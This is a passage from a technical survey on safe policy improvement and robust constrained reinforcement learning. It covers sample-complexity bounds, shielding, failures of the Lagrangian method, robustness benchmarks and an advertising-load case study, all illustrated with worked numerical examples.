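SPIBB's bound contains the term 2^S because an action might lead to any of the S states. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) remove this term by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the next state is state 1 and, if not, whether it is state 2. Each question has only two answers, so its error bound does not depend on the number of states. The questions appear only in the proof, and the algorithm stays the same. They improve the result further by replacing the general error bound with one designed for two outcomes.

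The table gives the number of records each state-action pair needs with four actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, δ = 0.1 and an allowed loss of 0.1.

| States | Laroche and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions | Two-outcome bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million | 22 million |

The improvement is large, but no hospital or company has 16 million records of every action in every state. Wienhöft and colleagues agree that these numbers are infeasible.

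In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the records of all state-action pairs known to follow the same probabilities. For example, a robot may be equally likely to slip on every square of a floor. They also remove actions whose best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees. In some test problems, each technique cut the data needed by about a factor of 100.

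A disadvantage of pooling is that one wrong estimate affects many states. In three of the test problems, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues note that these losses were within the allowed ζ, but that is not very reassuring. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors with N = 200, ζ was about 41. If each round is worth at most one point either way, no policy could score more than 40 points below the baseline.

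*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses the assumption that the baseline is safe. It uses the same data to build an interval for every transition probability and compute the worst-case chance of reaching a target without an accident. A shield then removes actions that make this chance too low, including actions the baseline would take. In a Pac-Man problem with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield were better than the average run without it. The method requires knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. It also formally compares the new policy with the shielded baseline, not with the policy in use.

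The shield checks each decision separately, without counting risks already taken. Suppose it permits up to a 20% chance of an accident. In some state, one action leads safely to the target, while another has a 15% chance of an accident and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The shield allows the risky action because the policy could still go safely to the target afterwards. But a policy that took the risky action every time would certainly have an accident eventually.

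*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to agents that use neural networks and keep collecting data as they learn. It shows that keeping each new policy close to the current one ensures steady improvement, and its algorithm matches or exceeds strong alternatives on a set of Atari games. Because the method relies on new data, it does not solve the problem of a hospital that has to decide from old records alone.

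### When the environment changes after the switch

All the guarantees for fixed datasets assume that the kernel at deployment is the one that produced the data. Thomas and colleagues state this assumption, and mention that advertisers often retrain their policies every day because customers' behaviour changes. If the kernel changes, a policy that passed the test could be worse than the one it replaced.

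The joint comparison can allow for such a change. The analyst takes a confidence region for the old kernel and adds every kernel within a chosen distance of some kernel in it. The new policy must be no worse than the baseline under all of them. If the set limits the sum of absolute changes in each row, the radius for sampling error and the radius for future change add up. Petrik and colleagues already allow their error limits to come from knowledge of the field instead of data, so their formulation does not have to change. But their approximation is harder to justify, as is SPIBB's use of counts, because transitions can change even when the baseline's data record them many times.

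As before, a machine in low gear earns 1 per step and fails with probability 0.1. A new policy would use high gear, which earns 1.2 per step and fails with probability 0.12. With γ = 0.9, the old policy is worth 5.263 and the new one 5.769. The table shows the smallest improvement under different permitted changes. It also shows roughly how many recorded steps in each gear are needed to confirm, using a one-sided 95% limit, that the new policy is no worse, if the observed failure rates match the true ones.

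| Permitted change in failure risk | Smallest improvement | Steps needed in each gear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.506 | 1,300 |
| Up to 1.05 times, separately for each gear | 0.239 | 5,800 |
| Up to 1.10 times, separately for each gear | −0.016 | No number is enough |
| Up to 2 times, the same for both gears | 0.226 | 5,100 |

The risk may also fall by the same factor. If the two gears' risks can change separately, allowing for a change of only 10% means never adopting the high gear, although it is about 10% better under the nominal kernel. If both risks change by the same factor, as they might with a bad batch of oil, the high gear is accepted even when the risk may double. An analyst who can justify assuming that a change would affect both policies alike will therefore reject far fewer improvements.

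This test only compares the new policy with the old one, so a policy that passes can still do much worse when the environment changes. If the risk doubles in both gears, the new policy's value falls from 5.769 to 3.797, although it is still better than the old policy.

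## Limits on harm that must hold in the worst case

A policy that beats the old one may still do more harm than an organisation can accept. A constrained MDP handles this by giving each step a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while its expected discounted cost,

$$C(\pi,P)=\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\big[c(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,c(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2c(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big],$$

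stays at or below a limit b. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, combined this model with the robust MDP. In a robust constrained MDP, the limit must hold for every kernel in the uncertainty set:

$$\max_\pi\ \inf_{U\in\mathcal U}V(\pi,U)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sup_{U\in\mathcal U}C(\pi,U)\le b.$$

Suppose the original machine incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends broken. With γ = 0.9, the discounted weights of all steps sum to 10, so the discounted time in failure is 10 − 5.263 = 4.737 under the nominal kernel. If the probability of failure may double, the discounted time in failure rises to 6.429 in the worst case. The machine therefore meets a limit of 5 under the nominal kernel but not in the worst case. It exceeds the limit once the probability of failure passes 11.1%.

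The operators can comply by resting the machine on some days, which earns nothing and carries no risk. If the risk may double, they can run it with probability at most 5/9 each day. This limit lowers the worst-case value from 3.571 to 2.778. If the nominal kernel is correct, it lowers the value from 5.263 to 3.704.

### Reward and cost can have different worst kernels

An analyst checks a given policy by running the robust recursion twice, once to minimise the reward and once to maximise the cost. For the machine, both runs find the same kernel, because a failure ends the income and adds to the cost.

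The two kernels differ in an example from *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025). We can think of it as a factory line that earns 1 per step while it is producing. At each step the operators may request an inspection, which takes one step and earns nothing. A request succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The line's discounted time under inspection must reach a set minimum. The worst case for production is that requests often succeed, while the worst case for inspection is that they rarely do.

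With γ = 0.5 and a required inspection time of 0.1, the worst-case values are as follows. (Ma and colleagues set the requirement at 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 0.222.)

| Policy | Production | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Never request | 2.000 | 0 |
| Request with probability 0.42 at each step | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| Always request | 1.455 | 0.222 |
| Toss a coin once: always request (45%) or never request (55%) | 1.755 | 0.100 |

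The second policy is the best that depends only on the current state. The coin toss does slightly better, and this difference causes problems for the usual solution method.

### Why Lagrange multipliers can fail

The usual method for constrained MDPs replaces the limit with a price λ on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and looks for the policy with the highest score

$$V(\pi,P)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi,P)-b\big).$$

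If the transition kernel is known, maximizing the score is easy for any fixed penalty weight λ, because r − λc acts as a single reward in an ordinary MDP. The algorithm raises λ if the resulting policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. If some policy stays strictly below the limit, then at the right λ the highest score equals the value of the best policy within the limit. This equality is called strong duality.

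In the example of the machine with a failure risk of 0.2, a Lagrange multiplier of 0.556 gives always running, always resting and every mixture of the two the same score, 2.778. This score is the correct constrained value, but the analyst still has to find the mixture that meets the limit. Doubling the risk is the worst case for both reward and cost under every policy, so the robust problem here is no harder than an ordinary constrained one.

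The factory line is harder. Under a known kernel, production and inspection time always add up to 2, so a coin toss at the start gains nothing over randomising at each step. This no longer holds when each value has its own worst kernel. The Lagrangian method gives 1.755, the value of the coin toss, while the best policy that depends only on the current state is worth 1.727. Ma and colleagues note that Zhang et al. (2024) proved strong duality for a different class of policies, in which the decision-maker draws a policy at the start of each episode and keeps it. For the factory line, this would mean no inspections in 55% of episodes, which the people responsible for safety might not accept.

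Even when strong duality holds, gradient methods can fail to find the best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) construct problems with only two transition kernels, where changing the policy improves the objective under one kernel but worsens the constraint under the other. The two gradients cancel, so a gradient method stops at a poor policy. For γ = 0.9, the loss is at least 17% of the largest possible discounted cost.

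This affects much of the early work. Russel and colleagues used a Lagrangian policy gradient method. Wang, Miao and Zou proved in 2022 that a method of this kind converges for contamination sets, but only to a point where the gradient is zero. Russel and colleagues' follow-up, *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021), draws each simulated next state from a single worst-case kernel, which is not enough if the worst-case kernels for reward and cost differ.

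### The epigraph method and its withdrawn guarantee

Kitamura and colleagues proposed to avoid adding the two gradients. Their epigraph form sets a target value y and looks for the policy with the smallest worst violation:

$$\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{\,y-\inf_{U}V(\pi,U),\ \ \sup_{U}C(\pi,U)-b\,\Big\}.$$

If the result is zero or less, some policy reaches the target within the limit, and the analyst can try a higher target. Otherwise the target is too high. For the machine, a target of 3 requires running with probability 0.652, which brings the worst-case time in failure to 5.40, above the limit of 5. A target of 2.5 requires a probability of 0.455 and brings that time to 4.50, which is within the limit. Repeatedly halving the interval between achievable and unachievable targets leads to a highest achievable target of 2.778.

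This reformulation is exact, but each target still requires a search over policies. Kitamura and colleagues used gradient descent, changing the policy at each step to reduce only the larger of the two violations. They claimed that this always finds a nearly optimal policy, using on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations for an error of ε, but have since withdrawn the claim in an erratum.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states, two actions and two kernels. Always choosing the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while always choosing the first has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Moving slightly from the second action towards the first, in either state where the choice matters, lowers the cost a little under one kernel but raises it more under the other. Every small change therefore raises the worst-case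 cost, so gradient descent stays near the bad policy.

They also prove that, with sa-rectangular sets, finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard, and so is even deciding whether any policy meets all the limits. No efficient algorithm can therefore solve the problem in general unless P = NP. Robust dynamic programming can still check any proposed policy, one objective at a time, so the difficulty is only in finding a policy that satisfies several worst cases at once.

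Gradient descent works under some conditions, for example if each policy has only one worst-case kernel. Ordinary constrained MDPs meet this condition because their kernel is known, so the epigraph method keeps its guarantee for them if every state can be a starting state.

The 2024 experiments are also still useful evidence of how the epigraph method performs in practice. They used small random problems with five limits and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The epigraph method quickly found policies that met the limits, both for a set of five kernels and for a Kullback-Leibler set. The Lagrangian method failed on the Kullback-Leibler set, and averaging its policies failed on the set of five kernels. The epigraph method is therefore a reasonable way to search for candidate policies, as long as the analyst checks the result with an exact evaluation. A suitable policy may still exist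 if the search finds none.

### Methods without multipliers

The algorithm of Ma and colleagues also avoids Lagrange multipliers. If the current policy breaks a limit, the algorithm updates the policy to reduce the harm which that limit restricts. If the policy meets all the limits, the algorithm records its value as the new baseline, and later tries to recover that value if it drops. After T rounds, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order 1/√T + c, where c is the largest total variation distance between corresponding rows of any two transition kernels in the uncertainty set. The bound on how far the policy can exceed the limits also includes a term of order c. More computation does not remove these terms, so the guarantee is useful only for small uncertainty sets. Ma and colleagues added c after public review exposed an error in the original proof.

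In a test on a four-by-six grid, the expected discounted cost of hitting obstacles or leaving the grid had to stay below 0.2. The training environment was deterministic, but the test environment had a slippery floor. The robust method learned a longer route away from the obstacles, while the non-robust method learned the shortest route, which could break the limit on a slippery floor.

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the epigraph method's series of targets with one problem. It minimises the larger of two numbers: the worst-case loss of reward divided by a large constant β, and the amount by which the worst-case cost exceeds the limit. If losses lie between 0 and 1 per step and β is at least 1/((1 − γ)ε), the best solution exceeds the limit by at most ε and gets at least as much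 reward as the best policy within the limit. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, β must be at least 100. Because of the 2026 hardness result, any guarantee of fast convergence to this solution must depend on extra conditions or leave some error.

### Expected cost and the chance of any violation

All these limits apply to an average. An expected cost of 1 could mean a cost of 1 every time, or a 1% chance of a cost of 100. Discounting can also make the expected cost small even when the machine is certain to fail eventually. If the machine has a 0.1% risk of failure per step and incurs a single cost of 1 when it fails, its expected discounted cost is 0.0099.

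To limit the probability of any violation, an analyst can fix the number of steps, assign a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to later ones, and leave out the discount. The state must then record whether a violation has already happened and how many steps remain. The expected total cost equals the probability of a violation within those steps. For the original machine over ten steps, this probability is 65% under the nominal kernel and 89% if the risk doubles, so a limit on it would be much harder to meet than the limit of 5 on discounted time in failure.

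Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the largest single cost in an episode, called the peak cost. Strong duality can then fail even when the kernel is known. In their example, one action earns 8 at a cost of 0.5 and lets the process continue, while the other earns 4 at no cost and ends it. The expected peak may be at most 0.4, so a policy can start with the costly action at most 80% of the time. A policy that chooses the costly action with probability 80% at every step earns 25.7, but the Lagrangian method gives 64.8. A policy could earn 64.8 by deciding only once, at the start, whether to continue forever, because repeating the costly action does not raise the peak.

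Mukhopadhyay and colleagues apply the two-number method of Ganguly and colleagues to this problem, but they do not prove that their algorithm converges. In tests on a balancing pole and a simulated running robot, the algorithm kept the peak cost below the limit when gravity varied. However, the tests varied gravity at random instead of using the worst case. Only the new method had trained with varying gravity, so some of its advantage may come from the training conditions.

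### Learning cautious costs from records

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning a constrained policy from a fixed dataset. The method labels each recorded state-action pair with the largest discounted cost that follows within a certain number of steps. It then generates more pairs and uses a classifier to find those that look unsafe or unlike the data. It deliberately overestimates the cost and underestimates the reward of these pairs, so the policy learns to avoid them.

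Tao and colleagues say they prove that these cautious estimates are valid. They base their claim that their algorithm is safer than its competitors on scores from DSRL, a set of benchmark tasks. They also say the labels rigorously guarantee long-term safety, but this assumes that any state from which harm is unavoidable leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps. Chance can also make the labels wrong. A machine with a 10% risk of failure per step survives five steps 59% of the time, and if a state occurs in only one recorded episode, a lucky episode makes it look safe.

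The cautious estimates protect against gaps in the records but not against a change in the environment, because the method has no uncertainty set to represent one. Bennett and colleagues' estimator can give an approximate upper confidence limit on the worst-case cost of a policy chosen in advance. With 10,000 recorded working steps and Λ = 2, a typical 95% limit on the machine's time in failure is 6.54, slightly above the true worst case of 6.429.

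### When no policy meets the limit

Worst-case limits can rule out every policy, which is a common objection to them. Suppose the machine can also fail while resting, with a nominal risk of 6% per step. If both risks may double, even always resting gives a worst-case time in failure of 5.19, so no policy meets the limit of 5. Under the nominal kernel, always resting gives 3.51, which is within the limit.

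With a single limit on harm and an sa-rectangular uncertainty set, an analyst can check whether any policy meets the limit before searching for one. The analyst ignores the reward and uses robust dynamic programming to find the lowest achievable worst-case harm. If that exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it.

The simplest way to make the limit achievable is to shrink the uncertainty set so that the risks can rise by a factor of at most 1.85. This figure is worth reporting, but it does not justify a smaller set. If the engineers still believe that the risks could double, shrinking the set only hides the fact that the limit cannot be guaranteed.

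A penalty for exceeding the limit always produces a policy, but which policy it produces can depend heavily on the size of the penalty. In this example, with a penalty below 2.89 per unit of excess cost, the best policy always runs the machine and exceeds the limit by 1.43 in the worst case. With a higher penalty, the best policy always rests the machine and exceeds the limit by 0.19. An analyst who uses a penalty should therefore report how far the policy still exceeds the limit.

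The organisation can also fall back on a policy it already trusts, such as its current one or a shutdown procedure. This works well if the fallback meets the limit in the worst case, but here even a complete shutdown does not. The operators then need a more reliable machine, evidence that the risks cannot double, or an explicit decision to accept a higher limit.

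## Testing policies in deliberately altered simulators

Engineers who train a policy in a simulator can test it by altering the simulator and measuring how well it performs. They might make a robot heavier, weaken its motors or delay its commands. *RRLS* (2024) offered six control tasks with stated uncertainty sets for such tests, and *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) added disturbances to observations, actions and rewards. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 learning algorithms, 6 standard and 14 robust, in 220 altered configurations.

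### Upper and lower bounds on the worst case

Each altered simulator has its own transition kernel. If the tested kernels U₁, …, U_m all belong to the uncertainty set, then

$$\min_i V(\pi,U_i)\;\ge\;\inf_{U\in\mathcal U}V(\pi,U).$$

As in a search for the worst kernel, the lowest test score is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case value.

Suppose engineers test the original machine, which nominally fails with probability 0.1, at failure probabilities of 0.12 and 0.15. Running it is then worth 4.81 and 4.26, respectively, so both tests favour it over an alternative worth 4. But if the failure probability can reach 0.2, the machine's worst-case value is 3.57 and the alternative is safer.

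The estimators for logged data are designed to give a lower bound, so they tend to underestimate the worst-case value instead. If the probability of failure can never exceed 0.15, an analyst who sets Λ = 2 gets a bound of 3.57 and rejects a machine that is always worth at least 4.26. Using both methods narrows the range. With 10,000 recorded steps and Λ = 2, a typical lower confidence limit is 3.46, so the worst-case value probably lies between 3.46 and 4.26. That gap is wide enough to justify testing higher failure probabilities.

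The upper bound applies to exact values, but a test gives an average over a limited number of episodes. With 20 episodes at a failure probability of 0.15, the standard error is about 0.55, and the average has roughly a one in ten chance of falling below 3.57. The lowest of many noisy scores is likely to be too low, so engineers should repeat the worst test with new episodes before relying on its result.

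### How RobustRLlib alters and grades its simulators

The 220 configurations cover locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. Most of them change one physical property, such as gravity, a robot's body shape, motor strength, friction or wind. A few oppose or rotate the policy's actions. Half of the configurations are for online algorithms, which learn by acting in a simulator, and half are for offline algorithms, which learn from about a million recorded transitions per task.

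Chen and colleagues sort the changes into four levels, mainly by their distance from the nominal setting. This table shows some of the changes, relative to the nominal value:

| Task and property | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, gravity | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% | ±40% |
| Racing car, surface friction | ±10% | +20% | −20% | −30%, −40% |
| Online maze, motor strength | −20% | +20% | +40% | −40% |
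| Offline maze, motor strength | −60% | −80% | −90% | −95% |

Level 1 in the offline maze weakens the motors more than level 4 does in the online maze, so the levels do not measure difficulty on a common scale.

Each algorithm trains five times with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues then freeze the resulting policies and run each one for 20 episodes per configuration. To compare tasks, they convert the average return R̄ into a score,

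$$100\times\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},$$

using fixed reference returns for each task. For the hopping robot, 0 is the published return of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. They average the scores over the configurations for each property, then over the properties in each task, and finally over the tasks.

The average score across tests is a much weaker guide to the worst case than the lowest score. The scores from the two machine tests average 4.53. Adding an easier test, with a failure probability of 0.08, raises the average to 4.96 but leaves the lowest score at 4.26. The benchmark's changes go in both directions, so some of them may make a task easier. Its pooled scores describe typical performance on a chosen list of changes, and a policy with a good average could still fail badly in one configuration.

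### Robust methods start higher but lose more

The robust methods outscored the standard ones at every level, by an average of 10.3 points at level 1 and 5.1 points at level 4. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

The lead shrank by 5.2 points because the robust group's average fell by that much more than the standard group's. This may be partly because a policy that already scores badly has fewer points to lose. The training conditions may also have contributed, since one of the robust methods, domain randomisation, varies the simulator during training. For the three locomotion robots, it varies gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%, the same range as level 1, so its policies had already been trained on these changes.

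### How much comes from the base algorithm

Most robust methods modify a standard algorithm, and a strong base algorithm can make the modification look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each family of robust methods with its own base algorithms and with the average of all six standard algorithms. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Family | Gain over own base | Gain over standard average | Methods with a matching base |
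|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | 9.5 [7.2, 11.8] | 3 |
| Online, changed training environment | 6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | 9.6 [7.3, 11.8] | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | 2.9 [1.3, 4.4] | 1 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | 7.6 [4.2, 11.1] | 1 |
| Offline, generative model of the environment | 2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | 9.8 [7.9, 11.7] | 3 |

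The generative models have the largest lead over the standard average, at 9.8 points. All three build on implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm, and beat it by only 2.5 points, so about three quarters of their lead comes from that algorithm. The ten methods with a matching base algorithm gain about 4.1 points over it on average.

Online and offline algorithms faced different sets of configurations, which also weakens the comparison with the standard average. Four of the six standard algorithms are offline, compared with eight of the 14 robust ones, and this mix could account for some of the difference between the groups, including the leads of 10.3 and 5.1 points.

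The comparison with the base algorithms is fairer but still imperfect. Two of the three online methods with a changed learning rule trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues took these budgets from the paper that introduced the two methods, but some of the gain may come from the longer training. The intervals cover only variation between training runs. Two of the five families also have only one method each in this comparison.

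### Other kinds of change, and several at once

In a separate test on the hopping robot, Chen and colleagues also changed what the policy observes, how its actions reach the motors, and how long signals take. The kind of change a method was built for did not reliably predict where it did best. Domain randomisation, which is intended for changed dynamics, outperformed the other methods when either dynamics or delays changed. A method trained against an adversary that distorts observations performed best when either observations or actions changed.

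Changing several properties at once lowered scores more than changing any one of them alone. In a hopping task and a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the strongest online method and the strongest offline method both fell below half of their nominal scores under combined changes. The main comparison changes only one property at a time. For the hopping robot, it tests eight altered settings each of gravity, body shape and motor strength, 24 in total. Combining these settings, with each property also allowed to stay at its nominal setting, would give 728 altered simulators.

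A policy can also score highly while violating a safety limit. In a test with a robot arm opening a drawer, two methods each succeeded in about 99.6% of episodes. The method that included a limit on joint strain stayed within it in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation without the limit exceeded it in every episode.

Engineers can better judge how severe a simulated test is when they can compare it with measurements from real equipment. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. The robot's real delay of 83 milliseconds fell at level 2 of the simulated delays, so level 1 was milder than reality. In simulation, the policy kept 95% of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. Brightness changes altered the images about seven times as much as blur did but had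 almost no effect on performance, so the size of a change does not reliably predict how much harm it does.

### What a claim of robustness should state

According to Wibowo and colleagues, researchers who claim that a method is robust should state what changed, by how much, and whether the change happened between training and use or while the policy was running. They should also state whether the policy kept learning afterwards, and report the result without the change and the variation between independent runs.

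Their own experiment illustrates why. They trained three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid, changed one part of the problem after 250 episodes, and continued training for another 150. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine success before and after the change with the speed of recovery.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
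| Dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Starting states | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Implementation of the policy | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Rewards | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN would rank far ahead if only changes to the dynamics were tested, but last if only changes to the observations were tested. Each score is an average of only five runs, and many of the smaller differences between scores are within the variation between runs.

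In results that Wibowo and colleagues take from *Robust Gymnasium*, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced a simulated running robot's return by 84% when applied to its observations and by 34% when applied to its actions. The same amount of noise may not be equally severe in both cases, so this does not prove that observations matter more in general.

In their classification, a disturbance added to an action after the policy has chosen it counts as a change in dynamics, so essentially all 220 configurations in the main RobustRLlib comparison test just one of the five components. The comparison shows only that frozen policies from robust algorithms scored 5 to 10 points more on average when the listed simulators changed in one physical property or disturbed the actions. Each policy's lowest score would be a useful addition because it is the only one of these figures that comes close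 to a worst case.

### Searching for the worst conditions

A fixed list of test conditions includes only those its designers thought of. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) instead trains a second algorithm to find conditions in which a given policy does badly. Searching for the lowest reward would mostly turn up network failures that no policy could handle, so the algorithm searches for the largest regret, measured against the best of several established methods under the same conditions.

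The search found conditions in which three learned policies lost 43–64% of the achievable performance. These policies choose video quality, control how fast a computer sends data, and distribute jobs among servers. The gaps were between 57% and six times larger than those found by the strongest competing search methods. In one realistic scenario, with a fast connection and occasional lost data, the policy for sending data achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, an established algorithm, although it outperforms such algorithms on standard benchmarks.

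The regret found this way is a lower bound on the worst regret, so it can make a policy look safer than it is. Hè and colleagues prove that it falls short of the worst regret by at most the search error plus the error of the reference methods. An analyst will rarely know either error, so the theorem does not usually give a numerical bound on the gap.

Another approach is to look for the point at which a policy starts to fail. *ROBOGATE* (2026) does this for robots by concentrating its simulated tests where success turns into failure. The machine is worth more than 4 at a failure probability of 0.15 and less than 4 at 0.2. Two further tests, at 0.175 and 0.1625, give values of 3.88 and 4.06, so the limit lies between those two probabilities. This kind of search works well when the value falls steadily as one property gets worse, but it takes many more tests when several properties interact.

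### Choosing how many advertisements to show

*Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a robust method on real changes in behaviour. Each time someone opens a social media feed, Meta's system chooses between a low and a high number of advertisements. More advertisements bring in more money but reduce the time people spend on the platform. The reward combines both effects, and the state includes the system's earlier choices because they affect people's later behaviour.

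They use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-function. Their uncertainty set makes the worst case very easy to compute if the value function v is a constant plus a weighted sum of features:

$$\min_u\mathbb E_u[v]=\mathbb E_p[v]-\rho\,\|\theta\|,$$

where θ contains the weights and ρ is the radius. The method subtracts this penalty, multiplied by γ, from every training target, and applies the same idea to neural networks. Training takes hardly longer than without it, while a competing robust method took about 50 times as long.

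Liu and colleagues trained on data from one morning and tested on data from that afternoon. They measured performance by the area under the cost curve, which is higher when a model better identifies sessions where extra advertisements earn a lot and reduce engagement only slightly.

| Method | Morning (training) | Afternoon (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust deep Q-network | 0.777 | 0.729 |
| The same network without the penalty | 0.785 | 0.696 |
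| Earlier method, with a separate model for each number of advertisements | 0.644 | 0.575 |

The penalty improved the afternoon result by 5%. Most of the improvement over the earlier method came from the Q-network itself. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures, and one afternoon is only one example of a change in the environment.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. The penalty lowers the target by the same amount for every state and action, so if the process never ends, the exact solution is the ordinary Q-function minus a constant, which leaves the ranking of sessions unchanged. The gain must then come from the penalty's effect on training, from how the method handles the end of a user's record, or from chance.

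Liu and colleagues deployed a decision tree that imitates the network, because it is faster and easier to interpret. In a three-week online test, they reduced advertising by about 0.5%, either in sessions chosen by the model or in random ones. With the model, time spent on the platform rose by 0.1% and the value of the advertising shown fell by 0.002%. With random choice, time rose by 0.08% and value fell by 0.25%. They report the ratio of time gained to value lost as 50 for the model and 0.32 for random choice. The model's ratio is very uncertain, because the 0.002% loss was not statistically significant. A loss of 0.02% would have given a ratio of 5.

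The online test supports using a model to choose the sessions. However, it did not include a version without the penalty, so it does not show whether robustness helped. Liu and colleagues leave off-policy evaluation and a realistic simulator to future work, and do not estimate how badly the deployed policy could perform if users' behaviour changed further.
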